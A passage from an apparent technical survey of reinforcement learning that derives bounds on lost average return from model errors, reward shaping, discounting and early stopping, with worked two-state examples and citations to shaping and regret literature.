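The $2\varepsilon$ bound holds even when choices are irreversible. Suppose the agent must pick one of two doors that lock behind it, and the rooms give rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 per step forever. The agent picks the wrong door only if $\hat r$ is at least as high in the worse room, which requires an error of at least 0.05 in one of the rooms. The agent then loses 0.1 per step, which is no more than $2\varepsilon$.

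### A missed chance of one in a thousand

The three-term decomposition no longer holds if the model's transition probabilities are wrong, and even a small error in them can greatly change a policy's occupancy measure.

Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 per step in a good state and, according to the model, the agent never leaves that state. In reality, the agent has a 0.001 chance per step of falling into a bad state, where the reward is 0, and the same chance per step of returning. Because the two probabilities are equal, it spends half its time in each state. Its true average return is therefore 0.5, even though the reward is exactly right ($\varepsilon=0$). An error of 0.001 in the reward could have changed the return by at most 0.001.

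The loss depends on what else the agent could have done. If a second action in the good state gives a reward of 0.9 and carries no risk, the best policy takes it, and the agent trained in the model loses 0.4. If there is no alternative, the loss is zero, though the model still overestimates the return.

The relative value function $\hat h$ explains the size of the drop. In the model, an agent in the bad state takes 1,000 steps on average to leave and misses a reward of 1 at each step, so $\hat h$ is 0 in the good state and −1,000 in the bad one. The model omits a 0.001 chance of moving to the bad state at each step in the good state. With 1,000 lost per move, the expected loss is 1 per step in the good state. The agent spends half its time in the good state, so the average loss is 0.5 per step.

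### The general perturbation bound

Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lemma that covers errors in both rewards and transitions. They study environments that drift, such as a website choosing adverts for a changing mix of visitors, so the true rewards $r_t$ and transitions $p_t$ can vary with the time step. The agent follows a policy that is optimal in a fixed model, with best average return $\hat\rho^\star$ and relative value function $\hat h$. Writing $r_t(s)$ and $p_t(s'\mid s)$ for the rewards and transitions under this policy, they show that

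$$T\hat\rho^\star-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\operatorname{span}(\hat h)\,\Delta^p_t(s_t)+\Delta^r_t(s_t)\Big)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s'}p_t(s'\mid s_t)\,\hat h(s')-\hat h(s_t)\Big).$$

The left side is the total reward the model predicts over $T$ steps minus the sum of the mean rewards in the states the agent actually visits.

On the right, $\Delta^r_t(s_t)$ bounds the reward error at the current state. It has no multiplier, just as in the reward-only bound.

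The transition error $\Delta^p_t(s_t)$ bounds the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities, summed over all possible next states. The lemma multiplies this error by the span because moving probability from one next state to another changes the expected value of $\hat h$ by the amount moved times the difference in $\hat h$ between the two states, which is at most the span.

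Each term in the last sum is the difference between the current state's relative value and the expected relative value of the next state. Over a run, these differences mostly cancel, leaving $\hat h$ at the end of the run minus $\hat h$ at the start, plus random fluctuations with mean zero. Ortner and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the sum is at most $F\sqrt{2T\log(1/\alpha)}+F$, where $F$ is the span of $\hat h$. Divided by $T$, this bound goes to zero as the run gets longer.

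The proof starts from the equation for $\hat h$ in the model, where $\hat\rho^\star$ minus the modelled reward equals the expected change in $\hat h$ over one step. Replacing the modelled reward with the true one adds $\Delta^r$ to the error, and replacing the modelled transitions with the true ones adds the span times $\Delta^p$. Summing over the run gives the lemma. Zurek and Chen call this kind of comparison a simulation lemma and trace the technique to work from 1980 and 1999.

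If the errors are at most $\Delta^r$ and $\Delta^p$ everywhere, letting $T$ grow shows that the policy's true average return falls short of $\hat\rho^\star$ by at most $\operatorname{span}(\hat h)\,\Delta^p+\Delta^r$. Ortner and colleagues prove this for communicating MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1. They also bound how much the best average return can change when the environment changes, using the diameter in place of the span, and cite an earlier example showing this bound is the best possible.

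The transition term can still be reduced by a factor of 2. The proof in *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (Ortner, 2024) first shifts the relative values so that they lie symmetrically around zero. Their largest absolute value is then half the span, so the transition term becomes $\tfrac12\operatorname{span}(\hat h)\,\Delta^p$. Half of $\Delta^p$ is the total variation distance $\sigma$, the amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, so the term equals $\sigma\operatorname{span}(\hat h)$. The theorem requires the policy to have a single recurrent class in the model, but puts no condition on the real environment.

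In the example, $\sigma$ is the missed chance of falling and the span is 1,000:

| Missed chance per step | True average return | Shortfall from the predicted 1.0 | $\sigma\times$ span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 10 |

The bound is nearly exact in the first two rows but uninformative in the last two, because the shortfall can never exceed 1. It counts the error at every step, although the agent encounters the error only in the good state.

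When both chances are 0.001, using the relative values of the real process instead of the model's gives the exact answer. Ortner shows that one can calculate relative values from travel times. Up to a constant, a state's relative value is minus a sum over all other states. Each term in the sum is the share of time spent in that other state, times the reward there, times the expected number of steps to reach it. In the model, the agent spends all its time in the good state, so the bad state has value $-1\times1\times1000=-1000$. In reality, the agent spends half its time in the good state, so the bad state's value is −500 and the bound is $0.001\times500=0.5$. Designers can calculate the model's span of 1000 before deployment, but not the real process's span of 500.

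### From a wrong prediction to a loss

These results limit how much the model overstates the return of the trained policy. The loss also depends on how much the model understates the return of the best policy. If the error bounds $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ hold for every action in every state, the model's own relative values are enough for both. For any state and action, the model's optimality equation gives

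$$\hat r(s,a)\;\le\;\hat\rho^\star+\hat h(s)-\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat h(s').$$

Switching to the true reward and transitions changes this by at most $\varepsilon+\sigma\operatorname{span}(\hat h)$. Averaging over the occupancy measure of $\pi^\star$ in the real environment makes the $\hat h$ terms cancel, because the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. So the best true average return exceeds $\hat\rho^\star$ by at most $\varepsilon+\sigma\operatorname{span}(\hat h)$. Combining this with the bound on overstatement gives

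$$\text{loss}\;\le\;2\varepsilon+\sigma\big[\operatorname{span}(\hat h)+\operatorname{span}(\hat h_{\hat\pi})\big],$$

where $\hat h_{\hat\pi}$ is the relative value function of the trained policy in the model. The argument requires the best average return in the model, and that of $\hat\pi$, to be the same from every starting state.

The two spans can differ even if $\hat\pi$ is optimal in the model. Suppose the bad state has a fast exit that works with probability 0.001 per step and a slow exit that works with probability 0.0001. In the model, the agent never falls into the bad state, so a policy that uses either exit is optimal, but the span is 1,000 with the fast exit and 10,000 with the slow one. If the real chance of falling in is 0.0001 per step, the average return is 0.909 with the fast exit and 0.5 with the slow one.

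The same issue appears in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, preprint, August 2026), which considers a set of possible environments, each within total variation distance $\sigma$ of a nominal model at every state-action pair. Let $\rho^\star$ be the optimal average return in the nominal model, and let $H_0$ be the larger of 1 and the smallest span of any solution of the nominal optimality equation. Yang and colleagues prove that at least one policy that is optimal in the nominal model keeps an average return of at least $\rho^\star-\sigma H_0$ in the worst environment in the set. They don't claim this for every nominally optimal policy. In the example with two exits, $\sigma H_0=0.1$, and only the policy with the fast exit stays above 0.9.

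Their result assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a single recurrent class under every policy in every environment in the set. It also gives designers a rule of thumb that they can train in the nominal model if they can accept a loss well above $\sigma H_0$. If they need a loss below that scale, ordinary training may not be enough, and preparing for the worst case can take many more samples. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives guarantees under a weaker connectivity condition, also in terms of a span.

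Some problems have a small span by construction. In *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, Kantawala (2025) studies MDPs in which the reward is nearly the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action, and the next state depends almost entirely on the action. If this structure held exactly, a single action would be optimal in every state. Kantawala proves that when the deviations from it have size $\theta$, always taking that action loses at most $C\theta$, if $\theta$ is small enough, the deviations are bounded, and every policy keeps visiting every state. Kantawala does not specify $C$ or how small $\theta$ must be.

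In the exactly separable problem, the current state affects the current reward but not the next state. An agent therefore recovers from any mistake in one step, and the relative values differ between states only by the state's part of the reward. If that part lies between 0 and 1, the span is at most 1, and the span bound gives a loss of at most $2\varepsilon+2\sigma$.

At the other extreme, suppose the model correctly treats the bad state as inescapable but omits the chance of falling into it. The agent will eventually fall in and earn nothing from then on, however small the omitted chance is. The best average return in the model depends on the starting state, so no finite span exists and the theorem doesn't apply. The reward-only bound still holds in this MDP, because it compares policies under the same transitions.

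### Stopping short of the best policy

If training ends with a policy whose average return under $\hat r$ is $\eta$ below the best possible, the middle term of the decomposition is at most $\eta$ instead of zero. With correct transitions, the loss is at most $2\varepsilon+\eta$. With wrong transitions, $\eta$ is the shortfall in return measured in the model, and the two span terms above don't change.

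Stopping training early doesn't always increase the true loss. In the two-state example with the bonus for staying in B, an agent that starts in A and never discovers B has $\eta=0.1$ and a true loss of zero.

Designers can bound $\eta$ without knowing the best policy. Take any guess $b$ at the relative values and compute, for each state,

$$u(s)=\max_a\Big\{\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s')-b(s)\Big\}.$$

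The best average return is at most the largest $u(s)$, and the policy that picks the maximising actions earns at least the smallest $u(s)$, so $\eta$ is at most the difference. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) uses this idea as a stopping rule, with confidence limits in place of the unknown transitions. In the two-state example with the bonus, the guess $b=0$ gives $u=1.0$ in A and 1.1 in B, so $\eta$ is at most 0.1.

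A bound on $\eta$ that holds before training requires assumptions about the algorithm. Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, analyse approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the relative values of the current policy and choosing better actions based on those estimates. Let $e_{\text{eval}}$ be the largest error in the estimates and $e_{\text{imp}}$ the largest shortfall in choosing actions. In the long run,

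$$\eta\;\le\;\frac{(1+\mu_{\min})\,e_{\text{imp}}+2\,e_{\text{eval}}}{\mu_{\min}},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the share of time that any policy spends in any state. The effect of a bad starting point shrinks by a factor of $1-\mu_{\min}$ per round. Earlier bounds for discounted problems, converted to reward per step, become infinite as the discount factor approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, which is false in the two-state example. Murthy and colleagues suggest making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. With random actions on 1% of steps in the example, the best average return falls from 1.0 to about 0.99 and $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.005. If both errors are 0.0001, the bound on $\eta$ is then about 0.06. Reducing the random actions to 0.1% of steps recovers most of the lost return but raises the bound to 0.6. The bound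 is looser in large problems. With 1,000 states, $\mu_{\min}$ can't exceed 0.001, so when the two errors are equal, the bound is at least 3,000 times the size of either one.

### Judging the agent on a finite run

Average return describes an unlimited run, but any test or deployment ends after some number of steps $T$. For a fixed policy with relative value function $h_\pi$, the expected total reward is

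$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=T\rho_r(\pi)+h_\pi(s_0)-\mathbb E_\pi[h_\pi(s_T)].$$

*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) derives a more general version that also includes a loss for each suboptimal action. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) uses the same fact to justify measuring a learner against $T$ times the best average return. The last two terms differ by at most the span of $h_\pi$, so the expected reward per step is within $\operatorname{span}(h_\pi)/T$ of the average return. Comparing two policies over $T$ steps adds one such error for each policy.

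These spans are for the real environment, and the model may be a poor guide to them. For any $\sigma>0$, Yang and colleagues construct problems in which the nominal span and the worst-case span take any two values of at least 1. The return from a single run also varies more than the expected return. In Ortner and colleagues' bound on fluctuations, the error per step shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ rather than $1/T$. With a span of 1 and 10,000 steps, it is about 0.025 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.0001 for the expected return.

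When the span is large, even a long test can rank two policies in the wrong order. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* gives an example with two states, in which the agent's actions affect only the reward. One policy earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. Suppose the agent starts in the first state, leaves it with probability 0.001 per step, and returns with probability 0.0005. After 1,000 steps, the first policy has earned about 0.68 per step on average and the second about 0.32. The second policy overtakes the first in total reward only after about 2,600 steps. In the long run, the second earns 0.67 per step and the first earns 0.33.

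## Which changes to the reward cost nothing, and what do near misses cost?

Some perturbations cause no loss of average return, however large they are. The search for them began with bonuses that produced unintended behaviour. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a well-known 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned the bonus on each approach and lost no reward when it moved away. The remedy is to subtract exactly as much reward for moving away as the agent earned for approaching.

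### Potential-based shaping

A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Averaging over the possible next states gives the perturbation

$$\delta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This leaves the average return of every policy unchanged. Over $T$ steps the bonuses add up to

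$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because the potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total is never larger in size than $\operatorname{span}(\Phi)$, so dividing it by $T$ and letting $T$ grow gives zero. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, give this proof. The balance equations for the occupancy measure lead to the same result, because the agent gains and loses each state's potential equally often.

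In the two-state example, let $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$. Switching from A to B now gives a reward of 10, switching back gives −10, and the reward for staying is unchanged. The uniform error is 10, so the general bound allows a loss of $2\varepsilon=20$ in a problem where no policy can lose more than 1. The span of $\delta$ is also 20, but the range of $\delta$ and the actual loss are both zero.

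If some policy leads from any state to any other, only one other kind of perturbation has zero range, and that is a constant. To see why, suppose every policy has the same average return $c$ when $\delta$ is the reward. The relative value function $h$ for that reward satisfies

$$\delta(s,a)-c+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)\;\le\;0$$

for every state and action. A policy that picks all actions at random keeps returning to every pair, and its long-run average of the left side is zero. The left side must therefore be zero everywhere, which makes $\delta$ the constant $c$ plus shaping with the potential $-h$.

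Shaping can make the right action easier to find. Suppose we use the optimal relative values in the two-state example as the potential, $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=-1$. The shaped rewards are then 1.0 for staying in A, −1.0 for switching to B, 0.8 for staying in B and 1.0 for switching to A. In each state, the action with the highest immediate reward is now also the best in the long run, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead.

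Designers rarely know the optimal values, and a cruder potential helps less. Dai and Walter measure a task's difficulty by the reward an agent must forgo, compared with earning the maximum at every step, to travel between the worst-connected pair of states. The regret bound of UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm for average return, grows with this forgone reward. In their example, one state gives a reward of 0.89 and the other 0.90 whatever the agent does, and each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.05. Adding a potential of 0.1 to the better state changes the reward for trying to leave either state to 0.895, which is an increase in the worse state and a decrease in the better one. The forgone reward drops only from 2.2 to 2.1. Dai and Walter prove that shaping changes the forgone reward by at most a factor of 2 if it is finite and the best average return is below the maximum reward.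 They add that other algorithms, or discounted problems, might benefit more.

### The discounted form and the converse

For an agent that maximises discounted return, the harmless bonus is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The discounted sum of these bonuses over $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, which tends to $-\Phi(s_0)$ as $T$ grows if $\Phi$ is bounded. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves this theorem.

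With $\gamma=0.99$, $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$, an agent that stays in B receives $0.8-0.1=0.7$ per step, for a discounted total of 70 instead of 80. An agent that switches from B to A loses 10 immediately and then receives 99, for a discounted total of 89 instead of 99. Both totals fall by $\Phi(B)=10$.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with its action values set to $\Phi$. The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions using only the differences between action values in a state. The potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects.

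Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other bonus is certain to preserve the optimal policies. (Bahrpeyma makes the usual exceptions for multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant.) The argument uses only three states. From the first, the agent can go directly to a final state, where it remains, or take a detour through the second. The two routes give the same discounted bonus if the bonus has the potential form, but otherwise there are states for which one route gives more, say the detour by an amount $D$. If the true reward favours the direct route by $D/2$, the agent still takes the detour and loses $D/2$ in true reward.

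The converse concerns bonuses that must be safe in every environment. In a particular environment, many other bonuses are harmless, such as the bonus of 0.15 for staying in B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by characterising all the transformations that preserve a task's optimal policies.

### Shaping with the wrong discount factor

A designer may use the discounted form, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, in a problem where the agent maximises average return. The two forms look almost the same when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but the discounted one is no longer free. Its perturbation splits into two parts:

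$$\delta(s,a)=\gamma\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s).$$

The bracket has an average of zero under every policy. The remainder works like a tax of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$ on each step that the agent spends in state $s$, so

$$\rho_\delta(\pi)=-(1-\gamma)\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\Phi(s).$$

Two policies can differ in their average potential by at most the span of $\Phi$. The earlier bound, $\text{loss}\le\rho_\delta(\hat\pi)-\rho_\delta(\pi^\star)$, then gives

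$$\text{loss}\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(\Phi).$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $\Phi(A)=30$ and $\Phi(B)=0$.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −30 |
| Stay in B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | 29.7 |

Staying in A now scores 0.7 per step and staying in B scores 0.8, so the agent settles in B. The loss is 0.2 and the bound is 0.3, while $2\varepsilon$ is 60. The designer gave A the higher potential to attract the agent there, but in the long run this has the opposite effect, because the agent receives the bonus of 29.7 for moving to A only once and a penalty of 0.3 at every step it stays. An agent that discounts with $\gamma=0.99$ would not make this mistake, because the future penalties have a discounted total of exactly 29.7, which cancels the bonus.

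The agent stays in A as long as $\Phi(A)$ exceeds $\Phi(B)$ by less than 20. Just above 20, the loss is 0.2 and the bound is only slightly larger, so no smaller multiple of $(1-\gamma)\operatorname{span}(\Phi)$ would be a valid bound. A well-scaled potential stays far below this threshold. For example, the optimal discounted values are 100 in A and 99 in B, so using them as the potential gives a span of 1 and a bound of 0.01. The loss must then be zero, because the second-best policy is 0.2 worse than the best.

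The same bound holds for the opposite mismatch, where the agent discounts with $\gamma$ and the designer shapes with a different factor $\gamma'$. The bonus then differs from the harmless one by $(\gamma'-\gamma)\Phi(s')$, so the loss in discounted return per step is at most $|\gamma'-\gamma|\operatorname{span}(\Phi)$. Suppose the designer uses the undiscounted form ($\gamma'=1$) with $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=30$, and an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ starts in A. Moving to B earns a bonus of 30 at once and then 0.8 per step, for a discounted total of 109.2, compared with 100 for staying. The true discounted return of the move is only 79.2, so the agent loses 20.8 in total, or about 0.21 per step, where the bound is again 0.3.

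### Bonuses that pay the agent to go in circles

Many bonuses are not potential differences. For example, the soccer-playing agent's bonus for touching the ball is not subtracted when the agent loses the ball, so it rewards a means as if it were an end. If transitions are deterministic, the average return lost to such a bonus depends on what the agent can collect by going round in a cycle.

An agent that follows a deterministic policy in a finite, deterministic problem must eventually return to a state it has visited before, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. Its average return is the mean reward per step around that cycle. A randomised policy's occupancy measure is a mixture of the measures for single cycles. Writing $\bar\delta(C)$ for the mean bonus per step around a cycle $C$, the range bound becomes

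$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\max_C\bar\delta(C)-\min_C\bar\delta(C).$$

We only need to consider cycles that visit no state twice. The two-state example has three: staying in A, staying in B, and alternating between them. A bonus of $b$ for switching from A to B has a mean of zero on the first two and $b/2$ on the third. The agent ignores the bonus as long as $b$ is less than 2, because alternating then averages less than 1.0 per step. With $b=2.1$, alternating averages 1.05, so the agent alternates forever and gets no true reward. The loss is 1.0 and the bound is 1.05. If the designer also subtracts 2.1 for switching back, the mean bonus is zero on every cycle and the loss disappears.

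The bonus is analogous to a force field in vector calculus, and its sum around a closed loop of transitions corresponds to the field's circulation. Dividing that sum by the number of steps in the loop gives $\bar\delta(C)$. Around every loop, a force that is a gradient has zero circulation, and a bonus that is a potential difference likewise sums to zero. The bound therefore measures how far the bonus is from being a potential difference.

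Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use zero circulation as the intuition for safe shaping without discounting, meaning that the bonuses around every cycle should sum to zero. For average return, a weaker condition is enough: every cycle must have the same mean bonus per step, so a constant bonus is also safe. A constant bonus is not safe in a task that the agent can end, because a positive one rewards the agent for prolonging the task.

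With random transitions the agent no longer follows a fixed cycle, but designers can still separate the harmless part of a bonus from the rest. Subtracting any potential-based shaping from $\delta$ changes no policy's average return, so for every choice of $\Phi$,

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\operatorname{span}\Big(\delta(s,a)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')+\Phi(s)\Big).$$

For the bonus of 2.1, the choice $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=1.05$ leaves 1.05 on each of the two switches and zero elsewhere. The span falls from 2.1 to 1.05, which matches the cycle bound. A poor choice of $\Phi$ gives a looser bound but never a wrong one. (Some distances between reward functions use the same idea and ignore any difference that shaping can explain.)

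### Where an episode ends

In an episode of $N$ steps, the shaping bonuses add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term no longer vanishes, and it depends on where the agent is when the episode ends.

Suppose an agent starts in A with ten steps to go, no discounting, $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=10$. The best plan under the true reward is to stay in A, for a total of 10. The best plan under the shaped reward is to stay for nine steps and switch to B on the last one, for a total of $9+10=19$. That plan's true total is 9, so the agent loses 1 per episode, or 0.1 per step. In general, the loss in total return is at most $\gamma^N$ times the span of $\Phi$ over the states where the episode can end. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) proves a similar bound of $2\gamma^N$ times the largest absolute value of the potential.

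A single loss of this kind would not affect a long-run average. But if the task restarts in A after every episode, the agent repeats the same behaviour each time and loses 0.1 per step forever. The restart completes a cycle in which the agent gains 10 for entering B, with no later deduction.

The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. With a fixed horizon, the designer instead sets the potential to zero at the final step, whatever state the agent is in. The bonus on the last step is then $-\Phi(s)$, which doesn't depend on the action. Bahrpeyma points out that if the agent learns its potential during training, the designer has to impose this condition, since learning won't necessarily produce it.

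Giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential can still change which policy is optimal if the agent discounts and can influence the length of the episode. With a terminal potential of 10 and $\gamma=0.99$, the leftover term in the return is about 9.0 if the episode ends after 10 steps and 3.7 if it ends after 100. This gives the agent a reason to finish early that is unrelated to the task, while a negative terminal potential gives it a reason to delay.

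### Potentials that depend on the action

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, extend shaping for average return to potentials $\Phi(s,a)$ that depend on the action as well as the state. They describe their framework as the first for average return, although Dai and Walter had proved the case of state potentials a year earlier. Their bonus is

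$$F(s,a,s')=\Phi(s',a^\star(s'))-\Phi(s,a),$$

where $a^\star(s')$ is the best action in $s'$ under the true reward. Let $Q^\star(s,a)$ be the optimal action value for average return: the reward minus the best average return, plus the relative value of the next state. Jiang and colleagues prove that the function

$$\hat Q(s,a)=Q^\star(s,a)-\Phi(s,a)$$

solves a modified optimality equation with the shaped reward. After learning $\hat Q$, the designers add $\Phi$ back and pick the action with the highest sum in each state. This recovers the policy that is best under the true reward.

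That policy need not be best under the shaped reward, as Jiang and colleagues stress. The shaped reward adds the potential of the best action in a state when the agent arrives, and subtracts the potential of the action it actually takes when it leaves. The two cancel only if the agent takes the best action, so it gains extra reward by picking an action with a lower potential.

Suppose a designer advises against staying in B by setting $\Phi(B,\text{stay})=-0.5$ and all other potentials to zero. Switching is the best action in B and has potential zero, so an agent that stays there earns a bonus of $0-(-0.5)=0.5$ at each step. Staying in B now scores 1.3 per step, more than the 1.0 for staying in A, so an agent that maximises the shaped reward stays in B and loses 0.2 per step. The method of Jiang and colleagues avoids this loss by adding the potential back to $\hat Q$ before choosing an action.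 In B, $\hat Q$ is higher for staying (−0.7) than for switching (−1.0), but adding the potential gives −1.2 and −1.0, so the agent switches.

The designer can't compute the bonus exactly, because it depends on the best action, which the agent is still trying to find. Jiang and colleagues use the agent's current estimate of that action. They build the potential from advice written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a human is always visible". Following that advice might help a cleaning robot find litter. The potential is constant wherever the agent is certain not to violate the advice, and lower elsewhere.

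In their experiments, which included a robot sweeping a floor and a cart balancing a pole, shaping the reward with advice sped up learning. Even when the advice was wrong, the shaped agent learned the best policy, and faster than an agent without shaping. An agent that could not act against the wrong advice never found that policy. When the advice was perfect, this restricted agent did at least as well as the shaped one.

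### Shaping that changes during training

Designers may want to revise a potential during training, for instance because the agent's estimates improve. Ng and colleagues had suggested using the optimal value function as a potential, but the agent would need to have solved the task already to know that function. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current value estimates instead.

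Bahrpeyma's review sets out what survives such revisions. It builds on a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko from 2012 about a potential $\Phi_k$ that changes with the step $k$. The bonus must use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters:

$$F_k=\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s).$$

The terms then cancel as before, and the ranking of policies stays the same if all the potentials lie within fixed bounds. The same holds for average return with $\gamma=1$.

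When the potential changes over time, using its current values for both states of a transition is a near miss, because the state being entered should get its next-step value. Suppose $\Phi(A)$ is always 0, while $\Phi(B)$ is 3 on even steps and 0 on odd ones. An agent that enters B on an even step earns 3 and loses nothing when it leaves on the next step. It averages 1.5 per step under the shaped reward but 0 under the true one, which is 1.0 less than the best policy. With the correct pairing, entering B on an even step earns 0, because the potential of B has dropped by the time the agent arrives. In general, if no state's potential changes by more than $d$ per step, the incorrect pairing shifts each policy's average return by at most $d$, so the loss is at most $2d$. If the potential converges, the long-run loss is zero.

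A similar error can occur with replay, the common practice of storing past transitions and learning from them again. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. If the software recomputes the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old one for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recomputes both with the same current potential, each version of the problem has the right optimal policies, but the learner faces a sequence of different problems, and the theorem doesn't show that learning will converge.

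The guarantee also depends on what determines the potential. If the potential depends only on time, adding time to the state is enough for the argument to hold. If it depends on the agent's value estimates or stored data, the state must include those as well, and Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this enlarged problem does not carry over to the original one. None of these results apply when a learned reward replaces the original reward instead of being added to it.

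Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for novelty, are often not potential-based. Bahrpeyma describes one fix, Generalized Reward Matching, which subtracts every bonus in full before the episode ends. When the bonus measures information, Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling it at the end, because what the agent has learned is still valuable after the episode.

Their alternative is a potential $\phi(h)$ that depends on the entire training history $h$ (not a relative value here). They treat learning as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), whose state includes everything the agent has observed. They prove that a bonus always preserves the best learning algorithm if and only if it is a potential difference in this larger problem.

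For an agent that learns a policy in an ordinary MDP, Theorem 4.3 in *BAMDP Shaping* gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose $\phi$ is bounded and never decreases during training. Then for every tolerance $\tau>0$ there is a training step after which any policy that the agent learns by maximising its shaped return is within $\tau$ of optimal in true return per episode. The shaping changes the return of an episode of $N$ steps by

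$$\gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N})-\phi(h_t),$$

where $t$ is the training step at which the episode begins. Only the first term depends on the policy. A bounded, non-decreasing sequence converges, so eventually $\phi$ has less than $\tau$ left to rise, and no policy can gain more than that from the bonus. The proof requires episodes of equal length. If an episode ends early, the designers have to pay out the remaining bonuses at its last step.

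The theorem doesn't give the number of training steps, and $\phi$ could stay flat for a long time before rising again. But by the same argument, an agent that maximises shaped return in every episode loses at most the expected rise in $\phi$ during that episode, and these rises can't add up to more than the difference between the upper and lower bounds on $\phi$. If $\phi$ counts how many of 100 levers the agent has tried, the agent loses at most 100 units of reward to the bonus over all of training, and the loss per step tends to zero.

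Lidayan and colleagues tested such a count as a bonus in a task where one of 100 levers gave a reward. The bonus made the agent try more levers early on, and the agent still converged on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour, which lacked the potential form, left the agent alternating between the right lever and others.

Another experiment used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the top. When the agent received a direct bonus for distance from the valley floor, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential left the optimal policy unchanged but did not speed up learning, perhaps because the car lost the bonus every time it rolled back down. The agent learned to reach the goal sooner when the potential was a smoothed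 version of the greatest distance reached so far in training.

All these theorems compare the optimal policies of two decision problems, but one problem may be harder for a neural network to learn than the other. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning. In theory, adding a constant only shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Wiewiora's result suggests a possible explanation. If a potential acts like initial values, raising it everywhere makes untried actions look better at the start, so the agent explores differently.

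## How much is lost to a discount factor, an entropy bonus or a KL penalty?

Designers often change the objective on purpose, even when the reward is correct. They discount later rewards because discounted problems are easier to solve and better understood. They add an entropy bonus to keep the agent's actions varied, or a KL penalty to keep the agent close to a reference policy. Each change can lower the average return, but the loss has a simple bound.

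### Discounting

Let $V_\gamma(s)$ be the highest discounted return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_\gamma(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\gamma(s')\Big\}.$$

No action does better than the maximum, so for every state and action

$$r(s,a)\;\le\;V_\gamma(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\gamma(s').$$

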